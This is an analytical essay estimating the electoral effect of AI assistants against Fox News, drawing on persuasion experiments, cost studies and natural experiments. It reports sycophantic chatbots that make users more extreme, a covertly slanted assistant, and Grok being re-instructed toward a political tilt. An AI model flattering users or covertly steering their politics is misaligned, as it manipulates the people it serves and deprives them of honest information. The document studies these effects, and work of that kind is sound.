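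Only the effect of a single open conversation needs to be discounted for fading. The British experiments suggest that about 40 percent of that effect remains after a month. Fox's effect needs no discount, and neither does the effect of weekly assistant use, because people who use an assistant every week presumably keep using it until the election.

Converting changes in opinion into votes requires a much bigger discount. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) shows that AI can influence more than survey answers. But chatbots moved British policy opinions by about 9 points, and stated votes by only about 1.3 points in the US and 4.5 in Canada, or between a seventh and a half as much. A reasonable guess is that the effect on votes is a quarter of the effect on opinions.

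With both discounts, the estimate for open persuasion is 0.01 × 21 × 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.02 points. That is roughly 20,000 votes in an election the size of the one in 2000.

This estimate could be off by a factor of about 4 in either direction, giving a range from 0.005 to 0.08 points. This assumes that reach could be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, the conversion to votes by 2, the fading by 1.5 and the 21 points by 1.25. The first three factors are judgments, and the last roughly reflects sampling error. The range also assumes that the errors are independent, so the factors are combined by adding the squares of their logarithms, taking the square root and converting back. Multiplying the factors would give 11, but that would require every error to go in the same direction.

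A good count of how many voters have such conversations would improve the estimate much more than another experiment on how persuasive chatbots are. By the same arithmetic, knowing reach exactly would narrow the combined factor from 4.0 to 2.3, while knowing the effect of a conversation exactly would narrow it only to 3.9.

### The trouble with effects per minute

Dividing each effect by the time people spent is simpler, but it leaves out the considerations above. In the study of Fox's channel position, 2.5 extra minutes a week raised the Republican share by 0.3 points. A chatbot in the US experiment moved 1.3 percent of stated votes in about six minutes. At that pace, the chatbot's effect would be 13 points an hour.

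Fox's effect per hour depends on how far back one counts:

| Viewing that produced Fox's 0.3 points | Hours | Effect per hour | Chatbot's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.04 | 7.2 points | 2 times |
| One year | 2.2 | 0.14 points | 94 times |
| Four years | 8.7 | 0.035 points | 375 times |

The rows differ only in how much past viewing they count, and the data don't show how much of that viewing still affected votes in 2008. A reader who treats "0.12 points per weekly minute" as the effect of one minute of viewing gets the first row, which is certainly wrong as a measure of an hour's viewing.

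The chatbot's 13 points an hour is also extrapolated from shorter conversations. Nobody in the experiment talked for an hour, and the first few minutes, with the best arguments, probably have the largest effect. Comparing total effects over a whole campaign avoids both problems.

### What a persuaded voter costs

Campaigns already think in terms of reach and effect, because they pay to reach people in order to influence them. Chen and colleagues put AI persuasion into the same terms in May 2025. In two experiments with 10,417 people, they measured how readily people accept a message. They then bought advertisements to measure the cost of getting people to receive one.

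AI and ordinary campaigning did about equally well on acceptance. The first experiment compared a conversation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a three-minute video of a teacher, both supporting in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect was about 5 points a month later. The second compared the chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three issues, and the chatbot was no more persuasive.

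The allowance for fading also depends on how opinion is measured. In the first experiment, about 38 percent of the chatbot's effect remained on the yes-or-no question, compared with 57 percent on an average of three five-point questions.

For the cost of receiving, Chen and colleagues tried three ways of finding people to talk to:

| Method | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
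| Advertisements on Meta's platforms | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same, with a $1 payment for chatting | $2.64 | $53 |
| Prolific, the paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

The last column is the cost of a conversation divided by the lasting 5-point effect. The estimate for a YouTube video advertisement assumes a price of $50 per 1,000 viewings and a real-world effect of 0.05 points, which comes to $100 per persuaded voter.

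AI looks cheaper only because of how Chen and colleagues treated the advertisement. They asked 12 experts how much of an advertisement's effect in a survey would remain in the real world, where viewers needn't pay attention. The median answer was 14 percent, but they used the lowest, 1 percent, and didn't discount the chatbot's effect at all. They disclose this and call the calculation a bounding exercise, so the figures make sense as a case tilted in AI's favor.

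At the median answer of 14 percent, the advertisement costs about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than the chatbot. If the chatbot's effect also shrank to 14 percent of its measured size, the chatbot would cost $340 to $530 per persuaded voter. That reduction is probably too large, since someone who chooses to type replies is paying attention. But Chen and colleagues found that people from Prolific engaged more readily with the chatbot than people from Meta, so some reduction seems right. Anyone who quotes "$48 to $74 against $100" should mention that the $100 figure assumes 1 percent.

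The other problem was scale. Prolific had about 110,000 active American users, enough for 5,500 votes if all took part. On Meta, 8,253 people saw the advertisement offering a dollar, and 73 of them wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. Showing the advertisement to 130 million adults would produce about 57,000 votes, compared with 21,000 from a YouTube campaign reaching 42 million.

The two methods have almost the same average effect per person who sees the advertisement. About 0.9 percent of people start a conversation, which moves them 5 points, so the average across everyone is 0.04 points. Everyone sees the YouTube video, which moves them 0.05 points. But with the median expert's discount, the YouTube campaign would win about 290,000 votes, and the two methods would no longer be close.

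*Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that the study has since appeared in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science*, with the range now $48 to $75. Acceptance has changed more. Chen, Kalla and Le found in August 2025 that newer chatbots beat campaign advertisements. Conversations raised support for the tuition policy by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for the advertisement, and opposition to a higher minimum wage by 13.6 points. They put the advertisement's effect on the wage question at 5.9 points, adapted from the 2025 study.

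Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) also measured behavior in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. Their AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

If the lasting effect of a conversation grew by half, as the ratio of 20.3 to 13.5 suggests, the cost per persuaded voter would fall to between $32 and $50. This assumes that nothing else changes, including the number of people willing to talk.

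### Will anyone choose to talk?

Felix Simon, who studies AI and news at Oxford, thinks AI persuasion will stall because getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. In *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon points out that participants in the big British study were paid to talk to the AI. Outside a study, people avoid information they disagree with and find reasons to discount it, as they do with politicians and newspapers they dislike. *Don't Panic Yet*, which Simon wrote with Sacha Altay, also lists the difficulty of reaching a target audience among the reasons that fears about AI and elections are overblown.

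Ben Tappin and his coauthors make a similar point about their own experiments. In LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), they caution that long, information-heavy conversations may be the hardest thing to reproduce in the real world. Someone who leaves after one message misses most of the facts that made the chatbots persuasive.

The response rates from Wisconsin and Meta support both of them. The election results that Tadepalli cites are weaker support, because they involve AI-generated advertisements rather than conversations and because polling error would hide such small effects. Republicans did about 90 percent of the spending on these advertisements in the 2026 midterms, and the polls still underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. An error of that size would hide a shift of a fifth of a point, let alone a fiftieth.

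The strongest reply is that the developers of some chatbots already have an audience, which a campaign would have to pay to reach. According to Futurism's *Based Voters*, David Rand, an author of the US election experiment, told reporters that AI companies could meaningfully change people's minds if they "put a thumb on the scale".

That is true of reach, but it doesn't mean the developer would get a 21-point effect. The only estimate so far of how weeks of covert argument affect ordinary users is 1 point. To get the larger effect, the developer would have to turn ordinary chats into open political arguments, which users could notice and leave.

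Reach may also depend partly on what AI can do. *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch 2026) agrees that today's systems probably don't out-persuade professionals in the real world, but counts capturing attention and building relationships as persuasive abilities. If chatbots improve at those, the 1 percent figure will go out of date, as the 2025 tie between chatbots and advertisements did. There is slight evidence that some voters enjoy talking to chatbots. The texting firm with the 2.5 million messages says that a few people talk to its chatbot for hours.

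## Checking whether the comparison is valid

On a common scale, Fox News in 2000 and a slanted AI assistant are each estimated to shift the national vote by about a fifth of a percentage point. This comparison assumes that the two effects are the same kind of thing. Fox pushed nearly all its viewers in one direction, its viewers had chosen to watch it, and both the voters and the alternatives to Fox differed from today's. Any of these differences could make the media baseline too high or too low for AI, and some could reverse its sign.

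### Movement in both directions

An assistant writes a different answer for each user. It may argue against one person's view and flatter another's, so votes can shift in both directions without changing the totals.

Suppose 1,000 voters rate the Orange party from 0 to 100 and vote for it if their rating is above 50. They are split evenly among four starting ratings. One assistant agrees with everyone and moves each person 10 points further toward the side they started on. Another brings up whatever each person has overlooked and moves them 15 points toward the other side.

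| | No assistant | Agreeable assistant | Challenging assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 strong opponents | 20 | 10 | 35 |
| 250 mild opponents | 40 | 30 | 55 |
| 250 mild supporters | 60 | 70 | 45 |
| 250 strong supporters | 80 | 90 | 65 |
| Orange's share of the vote | 50 percent | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| Average gap between original supporters and opponents | 40 points | 60 points | 10 points |
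| People who change their vote | 0 | 0 | 500 |

An economist who compared election returns from towns with and without either assistant would find no effect, even though the agreeable assistant widened the gap between the two camps by half and the challenging one changed half of all votes.

If an assistant persuades the same share of each party's supporters to switch, the votes cancel out only when the parties are equal in size. If 60 percent of a town supports Orange and 5 percent of each side switches, Orange loses 3 points and gains 2. An assistant with no slant would therefore cut the larger party's lead, so it would seem to oppose Orange in towns where Orange leads and favor it in towns where Orange trails.

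Chatbots can have opposite effects of this kind. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, from a set of 30 that included how to invest money and how much of it to give away. People first said which way they were leaning. Then they talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one with instructions to support their leaning, or went straight to the decision. The analysis uses one regression:

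*choice* = α + β₀ × *Up* + β₁ × *Chat* × *Up* + β₂ × *Chat* × *Down*

*Up* is 1 for people who leaned toward a higher number and 0 for the rest, *Down* is the reverse, and *Chat* is 1 for people who had a conversation. The chatbot changes the gap between the groups by β₁ − β₂. If the groups are equal in size, its net effect is the average of β₁ and β₂.

For the ordinary chatbot, β₁ was -0.113 standard deviations and β₂ was 0.103. The average is almost zero, but the gap between the groups shrank by 0.216, about a fifth of its size without a conversation. The gap narrowed even though 62 percent of the points the chatbot raised favored the user's leaning. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the other 38 percent included things people had not thought of. The more supportive version had no detectable effect on either group.

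None of the 30 decisions involved a party or a candidate, which seriously limits the comparison. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on four political topics with 3,285 people. Short conversations with an overly agreeable chatbot made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and a disagreeable chatbot did the reverse. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, standard models had no effect on attitudes in these experiments, so the two studies' results are more consistent than they look. An ordinary assistant doesn't seem to drive people apart, but a more agreeable one might.

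They also seem to disagree about whether people want such an assistant. Rathje and colleagues found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the extra-supportive version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Both results make sense if ordinary assistants already agree with people about as much as people want. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 54 other models and found no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

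To detect opposite effects on different people, researchers need to know each person's position before the conversation. They also need a group that had no conversation, because people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, even without one.

Predicting who wins an election requires the net effect on votes, and the Fox baseline is probably too high for assistants whose effects partly cancel. But a net effect near zero could be badly misleading about how much assistants influence people, since large shifts in opposite directions can also produce it.

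### Who would have the conversation

Most AI experiments assign conversations to people who might never start one, so they can overstate or understate the effect on people who choose to talk to a chatbot. People who choose to talk to a party's chatbot may mostly agree with it already. If the persuasion rate is 10 percent, the chatbot raises support by 5 points in an evenly divided audience but by only 2 points in an audience where 80 percent already agree. But people who choose to talk to a chatbot may also trust AI more than most, and in the Canadian experiment the more trusting participants changed their views more.

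Researchers who study partisan television have the same problem. In *Persuading the Enemy*, de Benedictis-Kessner, Baum and colleagues (2019) dealt with it by combining free choice and forced exposure in one experiment to estimate persuasion separately for different kinds of viewers. Technology Networks' *Can the News Really Shape Your Views* reports that the effects differed between audiences.

There is some evidence on how voters react to the offer of a conversation with an AI. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign on the other side that wanted to talk to them about it. The descriptions varied in whether a human or a chatbot would do the talking and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

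People rated AI outreach less acceptable than human outreach, by 0.58 points on a seven-point scale in the US and 0.55 in the UK. They also saw it as a greater threat to their freedom to decide and said they would be more inclined to avoid the campaign in future. But they were no less willing to take part. The difference in willingness was 0.02 points in the US and -0.03 in the UK, and the confidence intervals rule out differences much larger than 0.2 points.

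Average interest in talking to the other side was 3.6 in the US and 3.8 in the UK on a scale that starts at 1, so Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's suggestion that it was already too low to fall much further isn't very convincing. A bigger problem is that people were describing what they would do. When Chen and colleagues advertised a real chatbot, fewer than 1 percent of the people who saw the offer wrote two messages, which is hard to reconcile with middling interest on a survey.

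The survey also suggests that a chatbot's audience would differ from a canvasser's. In the UK, the more people avoided political conversations, the more favorably they responded to an invitation from a chatbot compared with one from a human. The US result was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. In the US, people who thought AI was risky were less willing to talk to the chatbot. If both patterns hold in practice, chatbots would reach some people who refuse to talk to canvassers, and those people would be less wary of AI than the average participant in an experiment.

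What the audience knows matters as well as who is in it. Fox quickly gained a reputation for leaning right, as Martin and Yurukoglu note, so many of its viewers knew what they were watching. Several of the AI experiments hid the chatbot's purpose. The same two researchers who ran the outreach survey tested how much this matters in a later experiment with 1,500 British adults. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, used one chatbot for everybody and varied only what people learned about it beforehand:

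| What participants saw | Average shift toward the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| A label saying the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, plus the chatbot's persuasive aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

An effect from an experiment that conceals the chatbot's purpose may need to be cut by about half before we compare it with Fox's. Half is a rough guide because the experiment's disclosure differed from what a real voter would see. The instructions that participants read included an order to hide the persuasive aim, which would put many people off, so a plainer disclosure might reduce the effect less. But participants had to complete two rounds of conversation, whereas a real voter could leave as soon as the disclosure appeared, which might reduce it more. The reduction applies only to campaigns that disclose their aim, so a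 developer that secretly slanted its assistant would keep the full effect.

### What the assistant replaces

Time with an assistant usually replaces time with something else, so its net effect on a voter is its own effect minus the effect of whatever it replaced. Suppose an assistant moves its users 1 point toward the Orange party compared with no political information. If they would otherwise have watched a channel that moved them 3 points toward Orange, Orange loses 2 points when they switch to the assistant, even though the assistant moves users toward it. If they would have read something neutral, Orange gains 1 point. If they would have watched a channel that moved them 3 points away from Orange, it gains 4.

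Experiments mostly measure the middle case or something close to it. In Chen and colleagues' test of four leading models, for example, the comparison group watched a nonpolitical video or saw a blank page. Such experiments probably overstate the effect of moving from search to assistants, as the British comparison with search engines suggests, but they could understate the effect when people give up a channel with the opposite slant.

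The Fox estimates account for replacement, but nobody knows exactly what Fox replaced. Martin and Yurukoglu cite a 1996 report that, on full cable systems owned by TCI, Fox replaced any one of up to 12 different channels. Fox doesn't seem to have replaced local papers, since Widmer, Abed Meraim and colleagues (2022) found in *Media Slant is Contagious* that it had no effect on their circulation.

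Researchers could check whether an assistant replaces other media by recording what people read and watch before and after they get it. If the assistant leads people to watch less of a slanted channel, some of its apparent effect comes from that reduced viewing.

A good reply to this objection is that people who ask how AI affects elections usually want the net effect, which an estimate based on availability gives. The estimate is misleading only when someone applies it to a time or place where people would be giving up something different.

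### Effects on people who never use it

Fox also changed what people read in their local papers. Widmer and colleagues analyzed the opening words of 15.1 million articles that 718 American newspapers published from 2005 to 2008. They used speeches in Congress to identify two-word phrases that each party favors, such as "death tax" for Republicans and "gun safety" for Democrats, and calculated the share of each paper's articles that leaned Republican. Fox's channel number served as the instrument, as it did for votes.

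Where Fox's channel number was 11 lower, households watched it for about 23 more minutes a month, and the local paper's language was about a tenth of a standard deviation more Republican. This is equivalent to a rise of roughly 0.7 percentage points in the share of articles that lean Republican. Scaled up to about two extra hours of viewing a month, the effect would be half a standard deviation, or a quarter of the difference between Fox's language and MSNBC's.

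The newspapers were probably following their readers. They didn't shift in 1997–2000 or 2001–2004, but did in 2005–2008, by which time Fox was having a larger effect on votes. They also shifted in stories about schools and hospitals, which Fox didn't cover, so they can't simply have been copying the channel. Widmer and colleagues acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate changes in readers from changes in journalists and owners. The size of the effect is also uncertain. When the researchers average the articles' scores instead of counting Republican-leaning articles, only one of three versions of the estimate is significant at the 5 percent level.

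An experiment on individuals can't detect an effect that moves everyone in a town equally. Suppose 40 percent of a town's voters use an assistant that moves them 1 point toward Orange. The local paper then changes with its readers, and this moves all the town's voters half a point in the same direction. An experiment inside the town compares users, who have moved 1.5 points, with non-users, who have moved 0.5, and finds an effect of 1 point. Multiplying that by the 40 percent who use the assistant gives an average shift of 0.4 points across the town, but the true average is 0.9.

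Comparing the town with one that has no assistant would give the right answer here, unless the indirect effect is national. When a presidential candidate changes position because of what Fox viewers think, voters in every town hear about it, whether or not their town has Fox.

Indirect effects therefore tend to make the effects measured in AI experiments look too small beside those from studies of whole towns. The problem is milder for the 2000 election, because local papers had not yet begun to follow Fox. It may be greater for estimates from 2008 onward, although Widmer and colleagues leave open whether the changes in newspapers changed any votes. If assistants work the same way, their indirect effects would take years to appear, and a study of the first election or two would miss them.

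Some indirect effects hurt the source. If MSNBC adopted more liberal programming partly because of Fox's success, Fox helped create its own opposition. Campaigns that use AI could face a backlash too. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's survey, people thought worse of organizations behind AI outreach, by 0.55 points out of seven in the US and 0.48 in the UK, after only reading about it. A campaign could therefore lose goodwill among the many voters who hear about its chatbot on the news, even if the chatbot persuades the few who talk to it.

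### Different voters and changing assistants

The Fox estimate describes American voters in 2000. A common objection is that voters are now so partisan that few of them can be persuaded. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, the same extra viewing changes a centrist's vote more than twice as often as the median Republican's. If there are now fewer centrists, the electorate should be harder to persuade, and the old estimate would be too high for today's voters.

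The evidence that rising partisanship makes the 2000 estimate of Fox's effect too high for today is weaker than the argument. Ash and colleagues found that Fox's effect on presidential elections grew between 2004 and 2016, when partisanship was also rising. The wider choice of media today is perhaps a better reason to think the estimate is too high, since Fox had less effect where cable systems carried more channels.

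Assistants also change much faster than channels do. MSNBC took a decade to acquire a clear slant, while a developer can change an assistant's behavior for all its users in a day. An average over a whole campaign could therefore mix several versions. Repeating the same test on each new version would show how much this matters. Sycophancy seems fairly stable, judging by the comparison of 54 models, but persuasiveness is not.

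Since August 2, 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that this rule alone will hardly affect persuasion, because even in the group without a label, at least 98 percent of participants knew they were talking to a chatbot. A rule requiring campaigns to disclose a chatbot's purpose could make today's estimates out of date much faster.

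### Order of magnitude or false precision

One could argue that the comparison does more harm than good, because it can fail in so many ways. A figure such as 0.21 points looks like a measurement, but most of its inputs are guesses, and people will read meaning into the difference between it and Fox's 0.19. When Chen and colleagues asked 12 experts to discount an advertisement's survey effect for real-world conditions, the answers ranged from 1 to 60 percent, even though campaigns have used video advertisements for decades. There is little reason to think anyone can make the same conversion more accurately for a chatbot.

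Assistants may also belong in a different category from newspapers and television, because they can answer a person's objections during a conversation. If that ability matters a great deal, both the low and high ends of a range based on older media could be wrong for assistants.

One argument for using the baseline is that, without it, people might assume an election could shift as much as answers do in an experiment, such as 21 points on a policy question. Media effects on actual votes make this very hard to believe. Even NTV, the only independent national television channel in Russia, reduced the vote for the government's party by only about 9 points.

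The other alternative is expert judgment, which can be unreliable. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the results of their experiment, and 82 percent expected the chatbot to push people further apart, but it brought them closer together. That is a good reason to rely on measured effects, but it is also a reason for caution about the Fox comparison. Anyone who predicts the effect of AI from the effect of Fox is, like those experts, reasoning from something they know to an effect that nobody has yet measured.

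Despite these objections, the baseline is still fairly useful for open persuasion by campaigns. The earlier estimate was 0.02 points of the national vote, give or take a factor of 4. Suppose differences in audience add an error of up to a factor of 3, and indirect effects add another factor of 3. If these errors are independent, the combined factor is about 8, and the range becomes 0.0025 to 0.16 points, or roughly 2,500 to 160,000 votes in an election the size of the one in 2000. The factors of 3 are judgments, and the range is very wide. Even so, the estimate implies that campaign chatbots at their current reach probably matter less than Fox did in 2000, and that they could decide only a very close election.

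Ordinary use is harder to assess, because a range built by multiplying and dividing an estimate can never cross zero. The estimate of 0.2 points assumes that every assistant leans the same way. If the direction of the net effect is unknown, the range should be -0.2 to 0.2 points, and indirect effects could take the total outside it. For ordinary use, the baseline therefore gives a rough idea of the effect's size but not its direction.

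Even a rough estimate of the effect's size helps someone plan a study. The sample needed grows with the square of the precision required, so detecting an effect of 0.2 points takes about 100 times as many voters as detecting one of 2 points. If the baseline is wrong by a factor of 3, the planned sample will be wrong by a factor of 9. That is a large error, but it is much better than not knowing whether the study needs thousands of voters or millions.

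## Designing a natural experiment on AI assistants

Researchers could measure the Fox News effect because neighboring towns got the channel years apart. A new AI assistant often reaches a whole country on the same day, so researchers need another instrument, one that divides people by the areas in which officials count votes, such as towns. Several events come close to working as instruments, but few divide voters this way, and none of the natural experiments on AI described below measures votes.

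### Launches that reach some places first

The closest political example comes from Change.org, a website where people write and sign petitions. In 2023 it added an AI tool that drafts a petition from a short description. The United States, Britain and Canada got full access on October 2, eleven weeks before Australia. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) compares how petitions changed in those three countries with how they changed in Australia.

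Access lengthened the median petition by about 54 words, from 110, and made petitions more alike. Independent raters found the petitions written with access more persuasive, but the public didn't respond to them any better. The share of petitions that drew a comment within 30 days fell by 2.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.4 points to a rise of 1.3.

A comparison between countries can mislead when another event affects the outcome in only one of them. Australia held a national referendum on October 14, which could easily have affected what Australians petitioned about. Corpus and colleagues got consistent results when they added New Zealand and India to the comparison group, so this problem probably matters little for petitions. It would be much harder to fix for votes, because countries elect different parties on different days.

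A launch by language would be more useful if it split a single electorate. Suppose an assistant worked in German a year before it worked in French. Swiss towns on either side of the language border vote in the same referendums, so a researcher could check whether their votes moved apart during that year. But people on each side watch different television, and most new assistants handle both languages from the start.

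Language is a rough guide to who has access. Google launched AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, country by country. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) compares English Wikipedia with the German and French editions, but only about 40 percent of the English edition's traffic comes from the United States. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) gives the estimated traffic loss as about 15 percent.

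Companies also stagger launches by type of customer. ChatGPT's web search reached paying subscribers on October 31, 2024, free users with accounts on December 16, and people without accounts on February 5, 2025. The US presidential election fell between the first two dates, but five days of extra access for paying subscribers makes a weak natural experiment.

The February date is more useful because users didn't choose it. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) uses the browsing records of American households to compare people who had been using ChatGPT without an account with people who had used Google's Gemini. After the February expansion, ChatGPT use rose. Searches on Google, Bing and Yahoo showed no detectable change overall, but they fell by 36 percent in households that had searched relatively little before. The same method could show whether an assistant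 replaces visits to news sites, which would help explain an effect on votes, though the method can't measure that effect.

### Italy's 2023 block

Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT on March 31, 2023, citing privacy, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared software developers in Italy with those in Austria and France. In the first two business days of the block, the chance that an Italian developer with a listed employer released new software on a given day fell from about 2.4 to 1.2 percent. The widely quoted 50 percent drop in output comes from this result. The study found no reliable change in broader measures of the same developers' work, or among developers without a listed employer.

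The effect on releases disappeared within days, probably because people got around the block. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) finds that Italian searches about VPNs, which hide a user's location, rose 52 points on Google's relative scale on the first working day. So the block mostly changed the behavior of people who didn't care enough to evade it, and these compliers probably don't include the heaviest users.

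*Beyond Code* (2025) improves the design by following developers through the block and its lifting, with France and Portugal as comparisons. An effect that appears when access ends and reverses when it returns is unlikely to be a coincidence. Investors also reacted to the block. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) report in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* that the shares of Italian firms more exposed to the technology lost about 9 percent relative to those of less exposed firms.

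Italy had no national election during the block. A future block might coincide with one, but the whole country would lose access at the same time, and the government's decision could become a campaign issue.

### Outages

Outages are close to random, and there are many of them. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) lists 21 full ChatGPT outages in 2023 and 2024 that overlapped with US stock trading hours. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that trading volume fell during outages, especially for companies with fresh news. Before ChatGPT, Sismeiro and Mahmood (2017) used a Facebook outage to show that people read news articles in more depth when Facebook wasn't sending readers to them.

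This works for trading because exchanges record the time of every trade, but nobody records when voters make up their minds. An outage on the eve of an election could at most show the effect of last-minute questions, because it would not undo any effects of months of earlier use. Many users would also switch to a rival. During a ChatGPT outage in June 2025, searches for the Chinese assistant DeepSeek rose by 109 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Deepseek searches soar after ChatGPT outage* (2025).

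### Phones, messaging apps and free subscriptions

An assistant inside a messaging app reaches people who would never look for a chatbot. *WaLLM* (2025) notes that WhatsApp has more than three billion users and has carried Meta AI, ChatGPT and Perplexity. WhatsApp is therefore a good setting for studying ordinary use, but if an assistant launches to all its users in a country, the only comparison group is people without WhatsApp, who are unusual. If a phone maker limits an assistant to its newer phones, the people who get it will tend to be richer than those who don't.

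Free subscriptions bundled with phone contracts look more promising. In India, Google offered customers of the phone company Jio 18 months of its paid Gemini plan, starting with those aged 18 to 25. People aged 25 and 26 are otherwise much alike, so a difference between them that appeared only after the offer would be good evidence of an effect. Officials don't count votes by age, though, so the researcher would have to rely on a survey. Google also said it would soon extend the offer to all eligible customers.

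Rival offers are another problem. Jio's competitor Airtel offered about 360 million customers a free year of Perplexity's paid plan from July 2025, and OpenAI made its ChatGPT Go plan free for a year from November 4, according to BestMediaInfo's *Why Perplexity, Gemini and ChatGPT are free in India* (2025). A researcher could compare official election results in areas where Airtel had many customers with those in areas where it had few. But those areas may differ in income, and their residents could already use free versions of several assistants. The Airtel offer therefore changed which assistant people had and how much they could use it, more than whether they had one.

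### When one assistant changes its slant

A developer can change an assistant's politics overnight, much as the *Sun* changed sides in 1997. The best-documented case is Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In July 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that new instructions told Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased. *The New York Times* tested successive versions with political survey questions. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved right, mainly on the government and the economy, while about a third had moved left, mainly on social issues (FlowingData, 2025).

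The update affected people who already used Grok, but it also made the news, so some users may have joined or left because of it. Researchers would need to identify users before the update, as Ladd and Lenz did with newspaper readers, and keep them in the sample whether or not they kept using Grok. The Decoder reports that a separate version for businesses gave more neutral answers, so its users might serve as a comparison group. Votes would again be hard to measure because Grok's users are spread across the country. Researchers would need a survey or some accident that concentrated users in certain places, as a festival did for early Twitter users.

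Researchers also have to know how the assistant slanted its answers to each group of users. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 scripted conversations with six assistants and randomly varied the political identity that the user revealed in small talk. On abortion, a newer version of Grok stopped accommodating liberal users but still accommodated conservatives, while its average position stayed flat, so a single bias score would not have shown the change. On the same topic, Claude gave an answer to 35 percent of strongly conservative users and to almost no one else. An update that produced either pattern could change what one party's supporters hear without changing what the other's hear.

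Researchers have to collect evidence of a model's slant while the model is still available, because developers retire old versions. Fortune (2025) describes a team at MIT that asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost daily from July 2024 until the November vote. With such a record, a researcher could date a change in slant to within a day or two.

Two other studies use sudden events but measure political text rather than votes. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) finds an effect of an election on AI use: politics came up more often in AI conversations, inside and outside the United States, once the result of the 2024 election was known. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares Reddit comments before and after ChatGPT's release. If people had begun using ChatGPT to write their comments,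 the comments could have changed without anyone's opinion changing.

### How much data it would take

Even if an event split the electorate into areas with separate vote counts, the effect might be too small to detect. By the usual standard, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as statistically significant. To have an 80 percent chance of passing that test, the true effect must be about 2.8 standard errors from zero (1.96 plus 0.84). DellaVigna and Kaplan's within-district estimate had a standard error of 0.15 points, so they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 0.42 points, which is also the size of the effect they found.

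If AI use differs by 10 percentage points between two sets of places, and using AI moves people's votes by 1 point, then vote share differs by 0.10 × 1 = 0.10 points. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the amount of data, so detecting this difference requires (0.42 ÷ 0.10)², or about 18 times as much independent data. The Fox study used 9,256 towns, so this would require more than 160,000, far more than the United States has.

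| Gap in AI use between places | Effect on users | Difference in vote share | Data needed, relative to the Fox study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 5 points | 0.50 points | 0.7 times |
| 20 points | 1 point | 0.20 points | 4 times |
| 10 points | 1 point | 0.10 points | 18 times |
| 5 points | 1 point | 0.05 points | 71 times |
| 2 points | 1 point | 0.02 points | 441 times |

*Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* found that only 15 percent of registered voters planned to ask AI about candidates in 2026, so a 10-point gap between places is generous if "use" means asking about candidates. Young voters and voters of color were the most likely to plan to do so, which means that places with more of this use will also differ from others in age and race.

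The independence of the observations matters as much as their number. One cable company's decision could give Fox to several towns at once, so DellaVigna and Kaplan grouped towns with the same local company when calculating standard errors. A developer's nationwide launch of an assistant is also a single decision, so measuring its effect in 100,000 precincts doesn't provide 100,000 independent experiments. The Change.org study had 42,111 petitions from the eleven weeks but only four countries in its main comparison.

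An estimate is more precise when places are split evenly between those with and without access. When Martin and Yurukoglu corrected the Fox data, the share of towns recorded as having Fox rose from 19 to 55 percent, and the standard error within districts fell from 0.17 to 0.12 on the same towns. The more even split would be expected to produce most of that drop. With a standard error of 0.12, the multiple in the main example falls from 18 to 11.

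### Offering access at random

A randomized trial avoids most of these problems. It would go roughly like this:

1. Recruit voters months before an election, obtain their consent, and ask about their politics, their news sources and the assistants they already use.
2. Randomly assign them to an ordinary assistant, to versions with different slants, or to a search engine.
3. Record what they actually use and how often politics comes up.
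4. After the election, match them to official turnout records and ask how they voted.

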